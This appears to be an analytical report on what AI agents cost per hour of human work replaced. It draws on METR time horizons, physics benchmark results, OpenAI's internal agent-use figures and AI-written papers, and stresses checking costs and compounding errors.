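The effect is larger in the real data. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, or about 86 cents an hour for a task in the middle of that range. But it needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of that length. Dividing $10 by 1.5 hours gives $6.67 an hour, nearly eight times the 86-cent figure. Across several models, the critic found that the same calculation gave $5 to $59 an hour, 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon.

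Task length can't explain all of that, since a four-hour task is only 2.5 times as long as a 1.6-hour one. The rest probably comes from variation in cost between tasks. A spending limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that help extend the horizon, while a median describes a typical success. Ord's figure is useful for deciding how much to risk on a single task of unknown difficulty, but it isn't the average price of an hour of completed work.

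### Counting only the successes

The 3% figure may be too low, because at any given task length models may mostly solve the tasks that happen to be cheap for them. The critic acknowledges this and relies more on the trend than on the level. The ratio also stayed well below 100% at the 80% time horizon, where models solve most tasks and this selection has less room to skew the result. Including failed runs raised the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failures cost a lot, but made little difference for most other models.

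To address selection more directly, the critic counted every success above a cost limit as a failure and recalculated the horizons. With limits from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost ($30 to $3.75 an hour at Ord's wage), horizons since 2024 still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. Removing the expensive successes hardly slowed the growth, so they can't have driven most of it. This is fairly strong evidence against Ord's trend, although the strictest limits exclude some models altogether.

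The cost level is less certain. For most runs, the critic had only total token counts and assumed an even split between input and output tokens. This assumption fit the few runs with recorded costs reasonably well. Counting failed runs also raises the figure. If half of the runs fail and failures cost as much as successes, the 3% doubles to 6%, or $7.20 an hour.

That still assumes someone knows which attempts failed. METR's tasks have a scoring procedure, but work in an office or laboratory often doesn't. A two-hour task with a 50% success rate takes two attempts on average, which cost $14.40 at $7.20 each. An engineer who checks each attempt for 12 minutes adds $48. The total is $62.40, or about $31 per hour of work replaced, which is roughly a quarter of the engineer's hourly wage. Checking accounts for more than three quarters of the total.

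### Physics calculations for less than $3

METR's tasks are mostly software, which is only part of research. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems from across theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that would be hard to guess. The specialists often took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it enough to need a new calculation. In one case, the published work was about a black hole in five dimensions and the new problem required a result in four. Without hints, an agent had to work out which theory applied, adapt the equations and solve them numerically.

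Five agents each tried the problems once, with access to the web and software tools. The last column shows the cost of all 50 attempts divided by the number of correct answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Tokens | Cost at list prices | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 million | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 million | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 million | $95 | $2.79 |
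| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 million | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 million | $312 | $14.84 |

DeepSeek used 27 times as many tokens as Astra but cost a third as much. It also had the lowest cost per correct answer, but only for someone who can tell its 27 right answers from its 23 wrong ones. If a physicist spent half an hour checking each answer, at $50 an hour, the cost per correct answer would rise to about $48 for DeepSeek and $28 for Astra, making Astra, the more accurate model, the better value.

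Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI. If the expert would need eight hours, Astra costs 30 cents per hour replaced, and if two hours, $1.19. Experts in neighboring fields would take considerably longer, and for one who needed three days, the cost would be 10 cents an hour. Nobody timed the experts systematically, so these estimates are less reliable than METR's times for shorter tasks. One of the researchers, who had helped write the original paper on the black-hole problem, did spend about a day on it.

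Lenient marking probably doesn't explain Astra's result. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had made several more mistakes, but the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected versions. Astra missed only one problem, which none of the five agents solved.

Broader assignments cost more. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of end-to-end physics research, reports an average of $26.91 per task for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, more than 11 times its average on the defined calculations. Astra's median was $15.24, and one task in 20 cost more than about $91. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged $5.33 per task. Converting these figures to a cost per hour of human work replaced would require knowing how many tasks succeeded and how long people would have needed.

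### What $2,400 a day buys at OpenAI

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on the work its researchers delegate to agents. Without human intervention, agents finished an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed over those months, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate.

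These human times are estimates as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the six months before that report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A success rate that includes those tasks is little help in estimating cost without a count of the time people spent intervening.

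The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day. Because the researcher is also working during those hours, the $300 is the AI spending that accompanies an hour of human work, not the price of replacing that hour.

Dividing the cost by the agents' running time doesn't work either. Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day (5.7 eight-hour days), which gives roughly $53 an hour, but that figure divides a median cost by an average running time. More importantly, an agent can finish a three-hour human task in ten minutes, or run all night and produce nothing useful.

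The calculation requires the number of human hours in the successful tasks, which neither account gives. If a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks a day and 46% succeed, the agents replace 13.8 hours of work, and $2,400 comes to $174 an hour. With 40 such tasks a day, they replace 55 hours at $43 an hour. Both cases fit the published spending and success rate. The spending also covers other uses, such as technical help and monitoring experiments, which may be valuable without replacing a task of known length.

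Spending has grown much faster than the other measures. The median roughly quadrupled in about two months, from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Emberson found a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Running time per researcher didn't quite double over about the same period. If spending measured the human hours that agents replaced, agents would have had to replace about four times as many by October, and the success rates don't suggest a change that large.

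In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. In a team of ten, six people with agents would then do the work of ten without them. If the six each used $2,400 a day, they would spend $14,400 to replace the 32 hours the other four would have worked, or $450 an hour. This estimate is crude, and OpenAI's own cost of running its models is presumably below list price. But it is over a hundred times the $3.60 from METR's tasks, so heavy everyday use of agents can cost far more per hour than a successful run on a benchmark.

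### Why a cheap hour doesn't make a cheap paper

If every hour of research cost as much as an hour of these defined tasks, a paper that takes a person 300 hours would be very cheap. The table compares that hypothetical cost with the cost of an acceptable FARS paper.

| Basis | Cost per hour replaced | Cost for 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| *TheoPhysEval* problems, at eight hours each | $0.30 | $89 |
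| METR's tasks, at 3% of $120 an hour | $3.60 | $1,080 |
| Acceptable FARS papers | $33 to $177 | $9,800 to $53,200 |

The $1,080 is close to the $1,120 average cost of a FARS manuscript. That is partly a coincidence, since METR's tasks hardly need GPUs. Most of the gap in the table comes from FARS's low yield.

A defined task begins after someone has chosen the question. Chandra and colleagues note that a calculation with a checkable answer comes only late in the scientific process, after a physicist has decided what to ask and found a version that can be solved. In their experience, agents that propose their own problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting and are poor at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. Chandra and colleagues haven't measured this, and other researchers may have had better results. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up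 a minimal share of the text that agents generated between January and August. OpenAI staff credit people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but say the company's Codex agent helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

An agent that chooses its questions poorly wastes money even when it makes no mistakes. DeepScientist, the system that searched for better machine-learning methods, ran about 52 tests for each success. An agent could run all 52 correctly and score 100% on a benchmark made of those tests, yet 51 of them would contribute little to the paper. Counting all 52 as human work replaced would greatly overstate the work the paper needed, because an experienced researcher would probably have skipped many of them.

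Most defined tasks also leave out experimental design. A physics problem in *TheoPhysEval* specifies the system and the quantity to calculate, but a paper's author has to decide which comparisons would convince a skeptic and how many datasets are enough. AI-written papers are often weak in these areas even when their code runs properly.

A new result also has to be checked without the answer key that a benchmark provides, and the steps of a paper depend on each other. In one set of linked problems in *TheoPhysEval*, GLM made a sign error early on and carried it through the later problems. OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others.

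Small error rates add up over a long project. A 300-hour paper contains about 38 day-long steps. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time, as Astra did in physics, and errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake more than half the time. Checking each step for half an hour would take 19 hours and cost $950 at $50 an hour, over ten times the $89 for the calculations.

The savings therefore depend on how much of a paper consists of defined tasks. If they make up half of the 300 hours and a person does the rest, the AI's 150 hours cost $540 at $3.60 an hour, and the person's 150 hours cost $7,500 at $50. The paper costs $8,040 before any checking, compared with $15,000 for a person working alone. Making the AI free would save only another $540, while giving it 50 more hours of the person's work at the same price and quality would save $2,320.
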